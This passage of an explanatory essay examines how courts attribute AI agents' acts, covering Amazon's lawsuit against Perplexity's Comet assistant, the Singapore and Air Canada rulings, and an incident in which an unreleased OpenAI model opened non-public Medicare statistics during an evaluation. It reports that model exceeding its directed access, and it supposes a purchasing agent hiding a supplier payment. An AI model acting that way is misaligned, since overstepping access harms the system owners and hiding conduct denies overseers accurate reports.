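Perplexity, an AI company, makes a web browser called Comet with an assistant that can log in to a user's Amazon account, compare products and place orders. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products had no permission to use the store. Perplexity declined to make the assistant identify itself in a way that would have let Amazon block it.

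Amazon sued Perplexity over its AI assistant in November 2025, mainly under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a 1986 law that prohibits accessing computers without authorisation. Amazon said the assistant created security risks, partly by sending private account information to Perplexity's servers. Perplexity replied that Amazon wanted to block AI shoppers because they don't look at advertisements.

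The statute's wording left open whose permission counted when the customer let the assistant use her account but Amazon didn't, and who was "accessing" Amazon's computers. On 9 March 2026, District Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order, against Perplexity. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that she thought Perplexity needed Amazon's permission whether or not the customer had agreed.

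At the appeal hearing, one judge suggested that the customer might be giving Perplexity a key, which Perplexity then used to enter Amazon's computers. He said much of the case "turns on the proper analogy", Stockopedia reports. Another judge said the 1986 law was "not really built" to consider AI and asked whether an AI agent ever has intent.

On 4 August 2026, the Ninth Circuit appeals court overturned the injunction. It held that the customer accesses Amazon, with the assistant as her tool, and that Perplexity probably doesn't access it at all, because only the browser on her own computer contacts Amazon. The assistant sends screenshots of that browser to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions. *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2026) quotes the court's conclusion that the assistant "cannot operate wholly independently".

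A company that ran the browser on its own servers might therefore get a different ruling, even if the customer gave the same instruction and received the same parcel, and the shop had the same reasons for objecting. According to Retail Insight Network, the judges limited their decision to the facts before them and set no general rule for AI agents. In considering the public interest, they also thought an injunction would hold back new technology.

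Both courts were considering a preliminary injunction, so they judged only whether Amazon was likely to win. FindLaw (2026) reports that on 18 August Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the appeal. On 10 September the court left its ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The August ruling had sent the lawsuit back to the district court, so the courts may consider the question of access again with more evidence.

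### An event without a ruling

On 18 June 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model opened non-public statistics on a portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, while searching for answers during an evaluation. OpenAI says the model accessed no personal health records. The company learned of the event in August and told the Australian government on 10 September by emailing a public address.

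People have described the event in different ways. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) reports that at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised that the company's models had accessed government websites "in ways they were not directed to". He also called the breaches accidental. The committee's chair, Jo Briskey, called the Medicare incident "utterly unacceptable". According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, a "rogue" agent "infiltrated" the portal, and security experts considered it the first hack of its kind.

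"Infiltrated" suggests that the agent meant to get in, whereas "accidental" suggests that nobody meant it to. OpenAI has also used "misalignment", a technical term for an AI system doing something its users didn't intend, which leaves open whether the system had a purpose. None of these descriptions settles whether anyone broke the law. The committee was conducting an inquiry, not a trial, and Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that the government was still considering whether the breach was illegal. No court or regulator is known to have ruled on it since.

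The earlier rulings don't clearly resolve it either. The Ninth Circuit could attribute the shopping assistant's conduct to a customer who had asked for a product. The closest equivalent here was OpenAI, which ran the evaluation but says it didn't direct the model to the portal. An Australian court might hold the company responsible for whatever its systems do, as Rivers did with Air Canada. But if the relevant offence required intent, the court would have to find that somebody at OpenAI had that intent, or answer the American judge's question about whether an agent can have intent.

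### Whose conduct the courts classified

In all three rulings, the judges attributed a program's actions to people or companies, but they chose different ones. In Singapore, the relevant knowledge was the programmer's. Air Canada was liable as the owner of the website, and in the Amazon case, the person using the tool accessed the store.

The retailer's ethics board would get different results from each approach. If it considered what the manager who set up the purchasing agent knew, she would probably not have broken the gifts rule, because she knew nothing of the supplier's offer. If it treated everything the agent did as the firm's own act, the firm would have received the money, which would be hard to call a "personal benefit". That approach suited Moffatt's dispute but works poorly here, because the gifts rule exists to protect the firm from its own buyers. If the board treated the agent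 as a tool, it would have to decide who was using the agent when nobody had told it to take the money.

Courts can decide who pays by attributing an agent's act to a person or company, without describing the act itself. Rivers ordered a refund, but he didn't say whether a chatbot can make a promise or a mistake. The Singapore judges didn't need to decide whether B2C2's program knew anything.

This makes such rulings hard to use for training an agent. Hadfield and her collaborators' formal model gives each act in each situation a label. But if Boonen had chosen his fallback price to exploit other traders' errors, the majority's reasoning might have led to a different result, even though his program would have made the same trades. The label would then depend on the programmer's motives. A researcher could include those motives in her description of the situation, but the agent may be unable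 to observe them, in which case it couldn't apply the label.

### Delay and disagreement

Perplexity got its appeal ruling nine months after Amazon sued, and the conduct began before the lawsuit. Such delays are normal for courts but long for software. A purchasing agent that faced 100 unclassified questions a year would face about 125 in the time Moffatt waited for a ruling and more than 280 in the time B2C2 waited. It can also take months to learn that an event happened. OpenAI emailed the Australian government 12 weeks after its model opened the Medicare files, and Kwon agreed that the breach might otherwise have gone undiscovered.

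A quick order may not be a reliable guide. Chesney ruled about four months after Amazon sued, but the appeals court suspended her injunction a week later, and it never took effect (Ballard Spahr, 2026). A program that learned from her ruling would have classified the assistant's conduct as probably forbidden, but five months later the appeals court took the opposite view. Some lawyers already doubted the first ruling. In *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, McCarthy (2026) recalls calling it "a shockingly poor effort" to apply the statute to AI agents.

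The result was more consistent in Singapore, where five of the six judges who considered the defence of mistake, including the trial judge, ruled for B2C2. But the trial judge and the appeal majority disagreed about what the mistake was, so someone who correctly predicted the winner might still have got the reasons wrong. An agent needs those reasons to classify the next case, in which a programmer may know more than Boonen did.

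These cases can't show how often authorities disagree about automated conduct. They are only three rulings, from three countries with different laws, and disputes that reach a court are rarely typical. The ruling in Moffatt may have been the most predictable because a familiar comparison was available, but one small claim is weak evidence that this holds generally.

Mance quoted an English judge who said of the law of mistake that no one "could fairly suggest" there was "only one correct approach or solution". Hart would have welcomed the remark, though it doesn't settle his dispute with Dworkin.

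None of the three rulings concerned a program that had considered whether the rule applied to it. B2C2's software had no information about the law of mistake, and nobody suggested that Air Canada's chatbot had weighed the airline's duties to its customers. Two purchasing agents might both read the gifts rule and conclude that it was unclear, but one might report the payment and the other hide it. The rulings give little indication of whether a court would treat these agents differently or consider only what the people behind them knew and did.
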